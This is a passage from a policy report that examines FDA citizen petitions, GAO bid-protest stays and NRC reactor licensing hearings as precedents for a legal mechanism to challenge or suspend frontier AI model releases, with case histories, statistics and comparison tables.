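A citizen petition is a formal request for the FDA to take or refrain from an action. Anyone can file one, and patients' groups use them to ask for warnings or withdrawals. Brand-name drug companies found they could also use them against generics. They argued, often shortly before a generic was due for approval, that its maker had not properly shown that it worked like the original or was as safe.

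A petition could work as an informal stay. Filing one did not suspend the generic drug's application, but FDA officials often wanted to answer the petition's scientific questions before approving the drug, partly because the brand-name company might sue if they did not. A petition cost little to write compared with the sales that a brand-name company could keep during a few extra months without competition.

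GlaxoSmithKline filed petitions about the testing of generic versions of its nasal spray Flonase as its exclusive rights were ending in 2004. The FDA rejected the petitions in February 2006 and approved a generic the same day. Drug wholesalers sued, alleging that the petitions were a sham, and GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay them $150 million.

ViroPharma's Vancocin is an antibiotic capsule for a dangerous bowel infection. In 2006, the FDA decided that generic makers could rely on laboratory tests of how the capsules dissolve. ViroPharma petitioned the agency to require trials in patients instead, and added to its petition repeatedly over the next six years. In April 2012, the FDA rejected the petition and approved three generics on the same day. The FDA had spent part of that time developing its own testing standard, so the petition may not explain the whole delay.

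The FTC sued ViroPharma in 2017 over its campaign, in which the agency counted 43 submissions to the FDA and three lawsuits. It argued that the campaign had cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars. The courts dismissed the case because the FTC had used a power that applies only when a company is breaking the law or about to do so, and the campaign had ended five years earlier.

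Companies are hard to punish for their petitions even when the FTC acts in time. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and courts generally allow antitrust claims over a petition only if it was objectively baseless and the company filed it to hurt a competitor. A law that fined people for bad-faith objections to an AI release would probably face a similar defence.

### The 2007 reform

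Under section 505(q) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may no longer delay approving a generic drug because of an outsider's request unless the request is a formal written petition and the agency determines "that a delay is necessary to protect the public health". It must consider the petition separately from the generic's application, so it can approve the drug while the petition is pending.

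If the FDA decides to delay approval, it has 30 days to tell the generic's maker, summarise the issues and say what further data would help, so that the maker has a chance to fix the problem. The petitioner must certify that it has included unfavourable information it knows about, and disclose when it learned the main facts and who is paying for the petition. These rules make it harder to save an objection for the last moment or to file one through a front group.

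The FDA originally had 180 days to answer a petition. Congress cut that to 150 in 2012, and the agency cannot extend the deadline even if the petitioner agrees. The deadline does not require the FDA to wait 150 days before approving the generic drug.

| Setting | Colour additive objection | Other food additive objection | Petition against a generic drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | Anyone adversely affected, within 30 days | Anyone adversely affected, within 30 days | Anyone, by filing a formal petition |
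| What they must show | A specific objection in the proper form | Enough to persuade the FDA to act | That delay is necessary to protect public health |
| Automatic? | Yes | No | No |
| How long it lasts | Until the FDA takes final action on the objection | Until the FDA ends it | No fixed limit, though the FDA must answer the petition within 150 days |
| Who can override it | The FDA, by ruling on the objection | The FDA | The FDA |
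| Who pays if the challenge fails | The manufacturer carries the cost of the delay | The manufacturer carries the cost of any delay | The generic maker and drug buyers carry the cost of any delay |

### What happens to the petitions

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, and Daryl Wander studied petitions filed with the FDA from 2001 to 2010 and found that brand-name companies had filed 68% of them, mostly against generics. The FDA rejected about four in five of the companies' petitions against generics. Carrier and Carl Minniti later studied section 505(q) petitions from 2011 to 2015 and found that brand-name companies had filed 92% of them and that the FDA had granted only 8%. Many arrived shortly before a patent or another exclusive right was due to expire.

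The agency's own count is less one-sided. According to FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, it resolved 105 of these petitions in the financial years 2011 to 2015. It denied 72 outright and granted three in full and 26 in part. Petitioners withdrew the other four. The two sets of figures presumably differ mainly because they treat partly successful petitions differently.

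Over the whole period from 2008 to September 2023, the FDA resolved 265 petitions:

| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 189 | 71% |
| Granted in part | 58 | 22% |
| Granted | 10 | 4% |
| Withdrawn | 8 | 3% |

The FDA received 15 new petitions in the financial year 2015, according to Citeline's *Citizen Petitions Targeting ANDAs Recede, But Concerns Over Resources Remain*, and only four in 2023. The agency approved 841 generics and other drugs covered by section 505(q) that year, and petitions delayed none of them. The 2023 figures were still the latest annual ones on the agency's website in July 2026.

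Congress may not deserve all the credit, because the FDA was still resolving more than 20 petitions a year a decade after the reform. The agency thinks its September 2019 guidance may have helped. It announced then that if it found a petition's main purpose was delay, it would refer the petition to the FTC and name it in its annual reports. It made no such finding in 2023. The official count of delayed approvals would also miss any case in which a petition slowed reviewers without a formal FDA decision to delay the drug.

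The best defence of petitions is that the FDA has granted 68 at least in part, about a quarter of those it resolved. Some of these grants may have changed little, because a petitioner can ask for a safeguard that the agency already planned to require. But generics do sometimes have flaws. In 2006, the FDA approved a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL after seeing tests of only the 150-milligram tablet. Patients complained about the generic's 300-milligram tablet, and in 2012 the agency concluded that it did not match the original. The generic's makers took that tablet off the market.

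A brand-name company is well placed to spot such a flaw, since it knows the drug better than almost anyone. A rival AI developer may be similarly well placed to spot flaws in a competitor's model. Excluding competitors from a challenge process would remove some of the best-informed challengers along with the most self-interested ones. Section 505(q) lets competitors raise a concern but leaves the FDA to decide whether it justifies a delay.

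The FDA reports that it has met the reform's 150-day deadline partly by taking staff away from other work, including other citizen petitions. A doctor who asks for a warning about a dangerous drug already on sale may therefore wait longer while officials answer a drug company's objection to a competitor.

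## Bid protests that suspend government contracts

A company that loses a competition for a federal contract can usually stop the winner from starting work by filing a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 makes this stay automatic, sets a short deadline for a ruling, and in some circumstances lets the government proceed despite the protest. About half of protesters get some relief, although GAO rules in favour of very few.

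### How a protest stops the work

The protester must be an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract, and must allege that the agency broke procurement law. If it protests before the agency has chosen a winner, the agency may not award the contract until the protest ends. If it protests afterwards, the agency must tell the winner to stop work only if GAO notifies the agency within 10 days after the award or five days after the date offered for a required debriefing, whichever is later. At a debriefing, the agency explains its decision to a losing bidder. GAO has a day to notify the agency, so a company that files on the last day may miss the stay.

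The agency normally has 30 days to send GAO its records and response. GAO must decide within 100 days of the filing, or within 65 if it expedites the case, and it can dismiss a frivolous protest at once. Protesters can represent themselves and don't need to file formal briefs, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) explains. They post no bond and do not pay the other side's costs if they lose.

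Before 1984, an agency could let the winner keep working during a protest, and by the time GAO ruled, the work was often too far along to start again. Arnold & Porter's *Establishing Trends in Override Case Law* (2007) describes the stay's purpose as preventing continued work on illegally awarded contracts. The old automatic stay on deportation had a similar justification.

The agency can override the stay if it finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances will not permit waiting for GAO's decision. Before an award, this is the only ground, and Title 31 of the U.S. Code allows it only if the agency would otherwise probably award the contract within 30 days. After an award, the agency can also override the stay on the broader ground that the work is in the best interests of the United States. If it uses that ground, the same title requires GAO to ignore the cost and disruption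 of ending the contract when it recommends a remedy, so the agency cannot use the override to make a bad award too expensive to undo.

A protester can challenge an agency's override of a stay in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Supreme Foodservice GmbH v. The United States* (2013), a dispute over feeding American forces in Afghanistan, the judge found no immediate threat to health, safety or welfare that made the override urgent. Agencies seldom override stays. The law firm Pillsbury cites research that the Defense Department overrode fewer than 2% of the stays on its purchases.

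| Setting | The bid-protest stay |
|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | A bidder with a direct economic interest, by filing in time |
| What they must show | Nothing beyond a valid allegation that the agency broke procurement law |
| Automatic? | Yes |
| How long it lasts | Until GAO closes the protest, normally within 100 days |
| Who can override it | The agency, with written reasons that a court can review |
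| Who pays if the challenge fails | The agency and the winning bidder carry the cost of the delay |

### The protest over NASA's Moon lander

In 2021, NASA awarded SpaceX a $2.89 billion contract to build a spacecraft that would land astronauts on the Moon. Blue Origin and Dynetics, the losing bidders, argued that NASA should have picked more than one company or let them revise their bids once it knew it could afford only one.

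| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 April | NASA announces the award to SpaceX |
| 26 April | Blue Origin and Dynetics file protests with GAO |
| 30 April | NASA tells SpaceX to stop work under the contract |
| 30 July | GAO denies both protests, 95 days after they arrived, and the stay ends |
| 13 August | Blue Origin sues in the Court of Federal Claims |
| 19 August | NASA agrees to pause the work again while the court hears the case |
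| 4 November | The court rules against Blue Origin |

GAO found that NASA had wrongly waived one requirement for SpaceX, but that the mistake had not hurt the other bidders' chances. The stay suspended SpaceX's work under the contract for three months. The company could still spend its own money, and on 5 May it flew and landed a prototype of Starship, the vehicle its bid was based on.

The second pause was voluntary because a lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims does not trigger an automatic stay. NASA agreed to wait in return for a faster court schedule. Otherwise, Blue Origin would have had to ask for a preliminary injunction. A developer facing a lawsuit over a model might make a similar deal.

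A 2024 protest over portable satellite terminals went worse for the protester, ATP Gov, even though it won. The Air Force had told bidders that their terminals needed to have a military certification when they bid, but it chose iGov, which had bid $180 million for a terminal that needed recertifying. ATP Gov had bid $300 million for a certified one, and said it would have offered a better terminal if it had known that certification could wait.

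ATP Gov filed too late to get a stay, so iGov kept working. GAO ruled for ATP Gov on 12 December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force either reassess the bids or rewrite the requirements and start again. The Air Force refused because by then ending iGov's contract would be costly and slow. GAO (2025) thought this left the protester "with no effective relief". The Air Force also reasonably worried that it would end up with a more expensive and less capable terminal, so a stay might not have changed its mind, but it would have removed the argument that iGov had already done months of work.

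The refusal was unusual. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but it must report to Congress any agency that does not fully comply. In the following financial year, GAO reported that agencies had carried out every recommendation and that it had met its deadline in every case. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, however, GAO closed for 43 days. It extended its deadlines by up to the same period, which affected 249 pending protests and could prolong any stay that lasted until GAO's decision.

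### Why half of protesters get something

GAO received 1,587 cases in the financial year that ended in September 2026, including a small number of cost claims and requests to reconsider earlier decisions. According to Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026), GAO ruled on the merits of 412 and sustained 43, or 10%. Based on GAO's figures for earlier years, that is the lowest rate since its annual reports began covering this in 2001. Yet protesters got some form of relief in about 50% of cases.

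| Financial year | Cases filed | Rulings on the merits | Protests sustained | Share of rulings | Share of all protests with some relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 | 14% | 52% |
| 2026 | 1,587 | 412 | 43 | 10% | About 50% |

The high number of sustained protests in 2023 came largely from disputes over a single government-wide contract for information technology.

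Far more protesters get some relief than win a ruling, because agencies often take "corrective action" before GAO rules. An agency might reassess the bids, reopen talks with the bidders or rewrite its requirements, and GAO then usually closes the protest. In 2026, only about one in 20 protesters who got relief got it through a ruling. Corrective action does not guarantee the protester the contract, because the agency may choose the same winner again.

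Some of this clearly corrects real mistakes. A protest forces the agency's lawyers to go through the file, often for the first time. GAO's lawyers also sometimes tell the two sides who is likely to win. GAO used this and other informal methods in 53 cases in 2025 and resolved 91% of those cases. An agency that gives in after hearing that it is likely to lose has probably made an error.

An agency may concede a protest that it expects to win because conceding can be faster. Suppose it would take the full 100 days to defend its decision but only 40 to reassess the bids and pick the same company. Conceding would save 60 days. This is risky because the losing bidder can also protest the new decision, and the court in *Supreme Foodservice* applied the automatic stay to such a second protest.

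The share of protests that identify a real error is probably well above the 3% that GAO sustains and below the 50% that get some relief. Agencies presumably take corrective action when they expect to lose and fight when they expect to win, which would leave GAO with mostly weak protests. But agencies do not have to report why they took corrective action, so nobody knows how many did so only to save time.

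Protests can expose serious errors. During a competition for a $1.87 billion contract to run services at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the Air Force accidentally showed one bidder all the other bidders' prices. It tried to restore fairness by sending the same prices to everybody. One bidder then cut its price by $72 million and won. Two losing bidders protested, and GAO ruled for both, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two Wrongs Don't Make A Right* (2026). The protester in GAO's *Reliance Test & Technology* (2026), decided on 13 October, was the company that had received the leaked prices and reported the mistake.

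### RAND's study of defence protests

In 2016, Congress asked for a study of whether protests were delaying military purchases, and RAND, a research organisation, carried out the study. In *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements*, Arena, Persons and colleagues (2018) analysed 11,459 protest actions at GAO from the financial years 2008 to 2016 and 475 cases at the Court of Federal Claims. They also interviewed defence officials, companies and lawyers.

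Companies protested fewer than 0.3% of defence contracts, although the number of protest actions at GAO roughly doubled over the period. That percentage includes a vast number of small, routine purchases, and larger contracts attracted more protests and more protesters. The release of a frontier model is much more like a large contract, so the low average gives AI developers little reassurance.

GAO took 41 days on average to close a protest action, compared with 133 days for a court case. GAO's average is well below 100 days because it includes protests that GAO dismissed or that ended in corrective action. It understates the total delay, since the contracting agency may need weeks more to redo its decision after the protest closes.

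Defence officials told the researchers that the rules encouraged companies to fill protests with "weak" allegations. Companies saw protests as a way to hold the government to account and said they would bid less often without them. They complained that some debriefings were so evasive that a protest was the only way to find out why they had lost. The researchers recommended better debriefings, which would be cheaper than changing the stay.

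The study found that 41% of protest actions led to a ruling for the protester or to corrective action. This share stayed stable as the number of protests grew, and Arena and colleagues concluded that companies were unlikely to protest without merit. The stable share supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because if agencies often concede to save time, the share would stay stable even if the protests got worse. It also does not address the officials' complaint, because a protest with one good allegation and nine weak ones still counts as a success.

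Small businesses filed more than half the protest actions, and GAO was more likely to dismiss theirs as legally insufficient. Protests succeeded more often when GAO issued a protective order, which lets the protester's lawyers see confidential records that they cannot share with their client. Companies with stronger cases may be more likely to hire lawyers, but access to the records probably also helps.

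### Incumbents who gain from delay

The company that already holds a contract has an extra reason to protest when it loses the next one. The agency still needs the work done, so it often extends the old contract until the dispute is over. An incumbent that earns $120 million a year at an 8% profit margin would make about $2.6 million during a 100-day extension, even if its protest failed. Defence officials told RAND's researchers that they believed incumbents protested for this reason.

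Pillsbury reports that 70% of incumbents' protests over task orders, which are individual orders under an existing contract, led to some relief. Incumbents know the work well and may notice errors that others would miss, but the rate may also reflect a greater willingness to concede among agencies that are paying for an extension.

Congress has tried to make weak protests more expensive. In 2017, it ordered a pilot programme in which large defence contractors would pay the Pentagon's costs if GAO denied their protests. The defence act for 2021 repealed the programme before the Pentagon had put it into effect. In December 2024, Congress asked GAO to propose a way to make losing protesters pay and a stricter standard for what a protest must contain.

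GAO did not endorse a loser-pays rule in its July 2025 reply. The next month, in *Warfighter Focused Logistics*, it explained that a protester must support its allegations with evidence. Crowell & Moring found no sign in the 2026 figures that this had led to many more dismissals.

The defence act signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to write rules that let officials withhold up to 5% of the payments an incumbent receives for an extension caused by its own protest. The incumbent loses the money only if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking a reasonable legal or factual basis, not if the protest is merely wrong. In the example above, the extension would bring in about $33 million, so the company could lose at most about $1.6 million and would still keep about $1 million of profit before legal costs.

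### Paying protesters to withdraw

A winning bidder can also be tempted to pay a protester to withdraw. From 1985 to 1996, companies could take protests over federal computer purchases to a board at the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency. A protest there usually suspended the purchase, and the protester could demand documents and question officials under oath. Some winners paid protesters to drop their cases, a practice known in the business as "Fedmail".

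A winning bidder that settles a protest pays the protester to end the delay, unlike a brand-name drug company, which settles patent suits by paying for more delay. Settling may cost both companies little, but it leaves any error by the agency uncorrected. It also gives companies a reason to bid for contracts they do not expect to win.

Congress responded in 1994 by requiring disclosure. If an agreement to drop a protest before the board involved public money, even indirectly, the parties had to file it with the board, which made it part of the public record. Two years later, Congress took away the board's power to hear protests.

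The same disclosure rule does not appear to apply at GAO, but other rules make these payments less attractive. Contractors generally cannot charge the government for the cost of fighting protests, so a winner would probably have to pay the protester from its own profits. Companies that agree on a payment before they bid are rigging the competition, which is a crime. A genuine settlement after the award is harder to police because the protester can withdraw without giving a reason.

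### How far the bid-protest model fits AI

The bid-protest stay has a fixed deadline of 100 days, whereas the FDA's stay on aspartame had none. The office that decides the protests hears more than a thousand similar disputes a year and can judge them quickly. An AI equivalent could also use protective orders, which would let a challenger's experts examine a developer's confidential test results but bar them from passing the results to a rival. But 100 days is a long time to delay a frontier model, more than five times as long as the suspension of Fable 5.

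The override would need more adaptation. In a bid protest, the agency that wants the work done also decides whether it is too urgent to wait. It would make little sense to let a developer override a stay on its own model, so the law would have to give that power to an official who might know much less about the model.

Protesters also have more at stake than many AI challengers would. They have spent money on a bid and usually want more work from the same agency, so they have a reason not to file worthless protests. A campaign group has no such relationship with a developer. A rival developer would have a commercial stake, but it could gain from the delay itself, as an incumbent contractor can in a bid protest.

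The largest difference is in what the office has to decide. GAO decides whether an agency followed procurement law and the rules it announced to bidders. It had to determine only whether the Air Force had applied its own requirement, not whether iGov's terminals worked. GAO can usually decide such questions from written records, and it held hearings in only three cases in 2025. Establishing whether a model is dangerous could take months of new experiments, and the experts might still disagree. A similar office for AI could more easily decide whether a developer had skipped a test promised in its published safety framework.

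## Public hearings before a nuclear plant may operate

American nuclear law lets members of the public challenge a reactor's licence application on safety grounds before a panel that includes technical experts. An objection that meets the entry requirements can hold up the licence until the panel rules. In the 1980s, disputes over emergency planning kept two expensive new plants, Shoreham and Seabrook, from running for years. Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, have since made it harder to delay a finished plant.

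### Getting a hearing

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to grant a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" by a licensing decision. The NRC generally presumes that people living within about 50 miles of a reactor qualify. Campaign groups usually take part on behalf of members who live nearby. A competitor that fears only lost sales generally does not qualify, so rivals have less opportunity to abuse these hearings than to abuse drug patent suits or bid protests.

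The petitioner also needs at least one admissible objection, called a contention. The NRC's hearing rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, require each contention to

1. state a specific issue and briefly explain the basis for it,
2. fall within the scope of the case and matter to the NRC's decision,
3. cite the facts or expert opinions that the petitioner will rely on, and
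4. identify the parts of the application that the petitioner disputes, or the required information that is missing.

Suppose a resident worries that a river could flood a proposed plant. She would have to find the flood height the company assumed in its application, cite a hydrologist or a study that supports a higher one, and explain why the difference matters for safety. A general claim that floods are dangerous would not be enough, but she would not yet have to prove that the company was wrong.

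Petitioners who live near a reactor must still explain the basis for their objections. Environmental Law Reporter (1974) reprints a ruling in which an appeals court upheld this requirement for people who lived where a major accident at a Minnesota plant would cause grave contamination.

In cases that began before December 2026, a petitioner normally had 60 days from the public notice to file. The company and the NRC's staff then had 25 days to respond, the petitioner had seven days to reply, and the panel was supposed to rule on admission within another 45 days. Anyone who missed the deadline had to show that materially different information had become available and that they had acted on it promptly. Anyone who signs a filing also vouches that it is not meant to cause delay.

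The panel is usually a three-person licensing board. Under the Atomic Energy Act, one member must be qualified to run hearings, and the NRC chooses the other two for their technical or other relevant expertise. The board resembles the panel of scientists that heard the aspartame objections. A board like this would be better equipped than an ordinary judge to assess a disputed jailbreak.

A petitioner that is refused admission also loses most of its access to the courts. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that only parties to an NRC licensing case can challenge the final licence in court, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue*. Sending comments to the agency does not make someone a party.

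Someone challenging an AI release would struggle to meet these requirements before launch. The resident in the flooding example can study a detailed public application long before the reactor runs. But California does not require a frontier developer to publish its report until the day of release, so a challenger without earlier access to the model would have little to cite.

### How an admitted contention delays a licence

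When the law requires a hearing before a licence takes effect, the NRC must wait for the board's decision on the contentions. This delay is automatic, but the board can end it early by rejecting the contentions as inadmissible. An appeal does not normally extend the delay, because the board's decision takes effect immediately.

Late contentions could also delay a licence. In *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC proposed to stop parties from delaying some licences "simply by filing" a new or amended contention. Under the proposal, a late contention would not count as pending until the board found good cause for its lateness.

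Most plants now operating in the United States needed two licences. A company first got a permit to build, often before the design was complete, and then applied for a licence to operate. Opponents could ask for a hearing at both stages. By the second stage the company had spent most of the money, so delay was expensive. A company that had borrowed $5 billion at 10% interest would pay about $42 million a month in interest while the plant earned nothing.

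### Shoreham and Seabrook

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Local officials were badly prepared, and in August 1980 the NRC began requiring much more detailed emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of each plant. Because the plans depended on police, schools and other public services, state and local governments could obstruct a nearly finished plant by refusing to take part.

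| | Shoreham, New York | Seabrook, New Hampshire |
|---|---|---|
| Early cost estimate | About $75 million | Under $1 billion for two reactors |
| Final cost | About $5.5 billion | About $6.5 billion for one reactor |
| Construction essentially complete | 1984 | July 1986 |
| Who refused to plan | Suffolk County, backed by New York State | Massachusetts |
| Full-power licence | April 1989 | March 1990 |
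| Outcome | Never operated commercially | Began commercial operation in August 1990 |

Shoreham is on the north shore of Long Island. In February 1983, Suffolk County's legislature decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to adopt a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The Long Island Lighting Company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. The county and state opposed that plan before the licensing boards. A state court ruled in 1985 that the company had no legal authority to do the work of the police.

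Seabrook is about two miles from the Massachusetts border, near beaches that are crowded in summer. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts refused to submit emergency plans for the six towns in his state within the planning zone. Seabrook's main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, could not charge customers for a reactor that was not running. It filed for bankruptcy in January 1988, the first major American utility to do so since the Great Depression.

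The NRC changed its rules in November 1987 to let a company rely on its own emergency plan when governments would not cooperate. It reasoned that officials who refused to plan would still try to protect people in a real accident, and would probably follow the company's plan. Seabrook eventually got its licence under this approach.

Shoreham also received a full-power license, after the NRC expelled the county and state from the case for defying orders to hand over evidence. But the company had already agreed, in a February 1989 deal with New York, to sell the plant to a state authority for $1 in return for rate increases. The reactor had run only in low-power tests, but these left it radioactive, and dismantling it cost more than $180 million.

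### How much of the delay the hearings caused

Hearings caused only a small part of these plants' high costs. The owners had spent most of the money before the dispute over emergency planning held up a finished reactor. New York's utility regulator found that Shoreham's owner had wasted about $1.4 billion through poor management. In August 1983, a crankshaft broke in one of Shoreham's emergency diesel generators, which power safety systems if the grid fails. The investigation and repairs took many months. Seabrook's owners ran short of money in 1984 and abandoned the second reactor.

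After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC issued no new operating licences for almost a year, and then required expensive changes to plants under construction. Without the accident, Suffolk County and Massachusetts would probably not have had an emergency-planning rule strong enough to use against the plants they opposed.

At Seabrook, 44 months passed between the end of construction and the full-power licence. Massachusetts's refusal was the main obstacle for the first 16 months, until the NRC changed its rules. The NRC would have had to deal with that refusal even without a right to a hearing. The hearings probably account for more of the remaining 28 months, although the company also needed time to write and test a substitute plan. Hearings also delayed the licence at Shoreham, but that plant closed because of New York's deal with the company.

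In more recent cases, hearings took a modest share of the licensing time. The NRC received an application for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 2008 and issued the licences in February 2012. Its staff finished their safety review in August 2011, so the final hearing and decision took about six of the 46 months. For two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida, the final hearings and decision took about 17 of 106 months. Opponents there raised a contention about chemicals in the plant's wastewater and lost.

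These shares, 13% and 16%, probably overstate the direct effect of objections because they include a hearing the law requires even when nobody objects. But the prospect of a challenge may lengthen the staff's review, since the staff have to prepare documents that will stand up at a hearing.

### Moving objections earlier

Congress made the first large change in January 1983. In a case about releasing radioactive gas from the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island, an appeals court had ruled that the NRC had to hold a requested hearing before it amended a licence. The new law lets an amendment take effect before a requested hearing is held if the NRC finds that it involves "no significant hazards consideration". Under the NRC's test, the change must not significantly increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a margin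 of safety.

The same act allowed temporary operating licences while a hearing continued. A plant would start at no more than 5% of full power, and its operator could then ask to increase it in stages. Congress initially set this authority to expire at the end of 1983. A limited preview of an AI model could serve a similar purpose during a dispute, though even a small number of users may have full access to the model's most dangerous abilities.

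The NRC created a combined licence for construction and operation in 1989, and Congress wrote it into law in 1992. Because one licence covers both stages, opponents have to raise most objections to the design before construction starts. The licence also lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, and the plant cannot operate until the NRC finds that it meets the acceptance criteria.

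At least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel, the NRC must publish a notice, and people then have 60 days to request a hearing. They must make an initial showing that the plant does not or will not meet a particular criterion, and explain how operating it in that condition would endanger the public. After granting a hearing, the NRC must still let the plant run in the meantime if it finds reasonable assurance that the public will be safe.

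| Setting | Separate operating licence | Fuel loading under a combined licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger the delay | Anyone whose interest may be affected | Anyone whose interest may be affected, within 60 days of the notice |
| What they must show | A specific, supported contention | A failed acceptance criterion and a resulting danger |
| Automatic? | Yes, while an admissible contention is undecided | No, because the NRC first considers interim operation |
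| How long it lasts | Until the board rules | As far as possible, no later than 180 days after the notice or the planned fuel loading, whichever is later |
| Who can override it | Nobody, apart from the temporary licences of 1983 | The NRC, by allowing interim operation |
| Who pays if the challenge fails | The plant's owner and customers carry the cost of the delay | The plant's owner and customers carry the cost of any delay |

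The two new Vogtle reactors are the only ones to have gone from a combined licence to commercial operation. No hearing before fuel loading delayed them. Construction problems were largely why they started about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate.

### Faster hearings since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 requires the NRC to finish hearings on certain combined licences within two years of accepting the application. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 calls for a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and on a licence renewal within a year. The NRC acknowledged that its existing hearing schedule would usually exceed these limits "by a significant margin".

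Hearings on contentions added time mainly because they generally started only after the NRC staff had finished their review. Under a final rule published on 3 November 2026, they start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the NRC's general counsel, who promised that a hearing would end no later than the staff's technical review. If he is right, most hearings will add no time to the licensing process.

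National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC expects most cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest ones less than six. The rule applies to cases announced on or after 3 December. The basic standard for admitting a contention is unchanged, but petitioners must now name the legal requirement at stake and say whether the application is wrong or incomplete. Contentions that raise new issues after a set date must meet a stricter test.

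The NRC dropped two proposals that would have hurt small groups more. One would have stopped non-lawyers from representing organisations, and the other would have made petitioners argue the merits before they were admitted. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), thought that the original plan promised a meaningful improvement but that the results would depend on how the NRC carried it out.

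The NRC has also reduced the hearings it must hold on some applications even when nobody objects. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026) quotes the agency's plan to take public comments earlier and let its staff concentrate on their reviews. A July proposal would also revise emergency planning requirements, along with much of the rest of reactor licensing, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

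### Whether hearings made reactors safer

There appears to be no complete public count of the contentions boards have admitted or upheld, but opponents rarely win outright. Companies have applied for combined licences for more than two dozen reactors, and no contention has led the NRC to refuse one on safety grounds. Opponents did win a case in 2012 over a planned reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, because the company that would have owned it was entirely foreign-owned. Boards can also admit people who have no right to take part but might be helpful. The NRC found only two cases since 2004 in which a board had done so. In one it made no difference, and in the other the Commission overturned the decision.

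The NRC's staff often oppose petitioners as well. In 2024, two groups asked for a hearing on whether Ohio's Perry plant could keep running until 2046. They argued that the application did not properly address leaks of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that had been found in nearby groundwater wells. The staff and the plant's owner opposed the request, according to Energy News Network's *Federal agency, Energy Harbor seek to keep citizen groups out of Perry* (2024). The groups' lawyer wanted to examine the evidence more closely than the staff might. The NRC renewed the licence in July 2025.

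Opponents had more influence on safety in earlier decades. In the early 1970s, the Union of Concerned Scientists and local groups used reactor hearings to question whether emergency cooling systems would work. The NRC's predecessor moved the issue to a national hearing, which began in January 1972 and took 125 days. Some government researchers testified that they had doubts about the systems, and the agency tightened its cooling requirements at the end of 1973. The change applied to reactors across the country, so it may have mattered more than any victory over a single plant.

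In January 1984, a licensing board refused to let the Byron plant in Illinois operate because it had lost confidence in the quality checks on contractors' work. Local groups, including the League of Women Voters of Rockford, had raised the issue. The company reinspected much of the work and found few serious defects, and the board approved the plant that October. The delay seems to have improved the evidence that Byron was safe more than it improved the plant's safety.

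Critics of the hearings can reasonably argue that the staff would have found many of these problems anyway, and that people who oppose all nuclear power have a reason to raise any contention that might cause delay. The NRC estimates that its proposed changes would have saved the public, industry and government $51.7 million over five years. That is small for an industry whose plants cost billions, although the estimate may not include the full cost of delay.

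The prospect of a hearing can be enough to make a company close a plant. In January 2012, Southern California Edison shut down one of the two working reactors at San Onofre after a tube leaked in a nearly new steam generator. The other reactor was already offline for refuelling, and the company later asked to restart it at 70% power. In May 2013, a licensing board ruled that Friends of the Earth, a campaign group, was entitled to a hearing first. Less than four weeks later, the company announced that it would close both reactors for good, citing uncertainty about when it could restart. The group had not had to prove that the restart was unsafe. However, the generators were faulty, and the company might have closed the plant anyway.

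## What the cases share and what a stay for AI would need

Outsiders have mostly delayed products by using a law that automatically suspended an approval or by persuading an official or a judge to act. Only the second option is available to someone who wants to delay a frontier model in the United States. A law that added automatic suspension would have to work much faster than most of the older systems, because a leading model may keep its lead for only about seven weeks.

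### The cases side by side

| Case | Who may trigger it | What they must show | Automatic? | How long it lasts | Who can override it | Who pays if the challenge fails | Delay and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otsuka's injunction | The patent holder | The four-part test | No | Until judgment | A court | Otsuka, up to its bond | More than 11 months; the appeals court upheld the order |
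| Fable 5 order | The Commerce Department | Unacceptable risk, with no neutral check | No | Until further notice | The department or a court | Anthropic and its customers | 18 days; Anthropic added a classifier |
| 2026 lawsuits against new models | State officials or injured private parties | Likely success, and usually harm | No | Usually until judgment | A court | The developer, beyond any bond | No order by the end of November |
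| FRONTIER Act order (bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | No | 45 days, then renewable terms of up to 90 | The Secretary, or a court after a final order | The developer | Not law |
| EU AI Act restriction | The European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No | No fixed limit | The Commission or the EU courts | The developer | Apparently unused |
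| Privacy complaints against Meta | A regulator, after complaints | A possible breach of data law | No | Until the regulator is satisfied | The regulator or a court | Meta | 11 months; Meta kept its basic plan |
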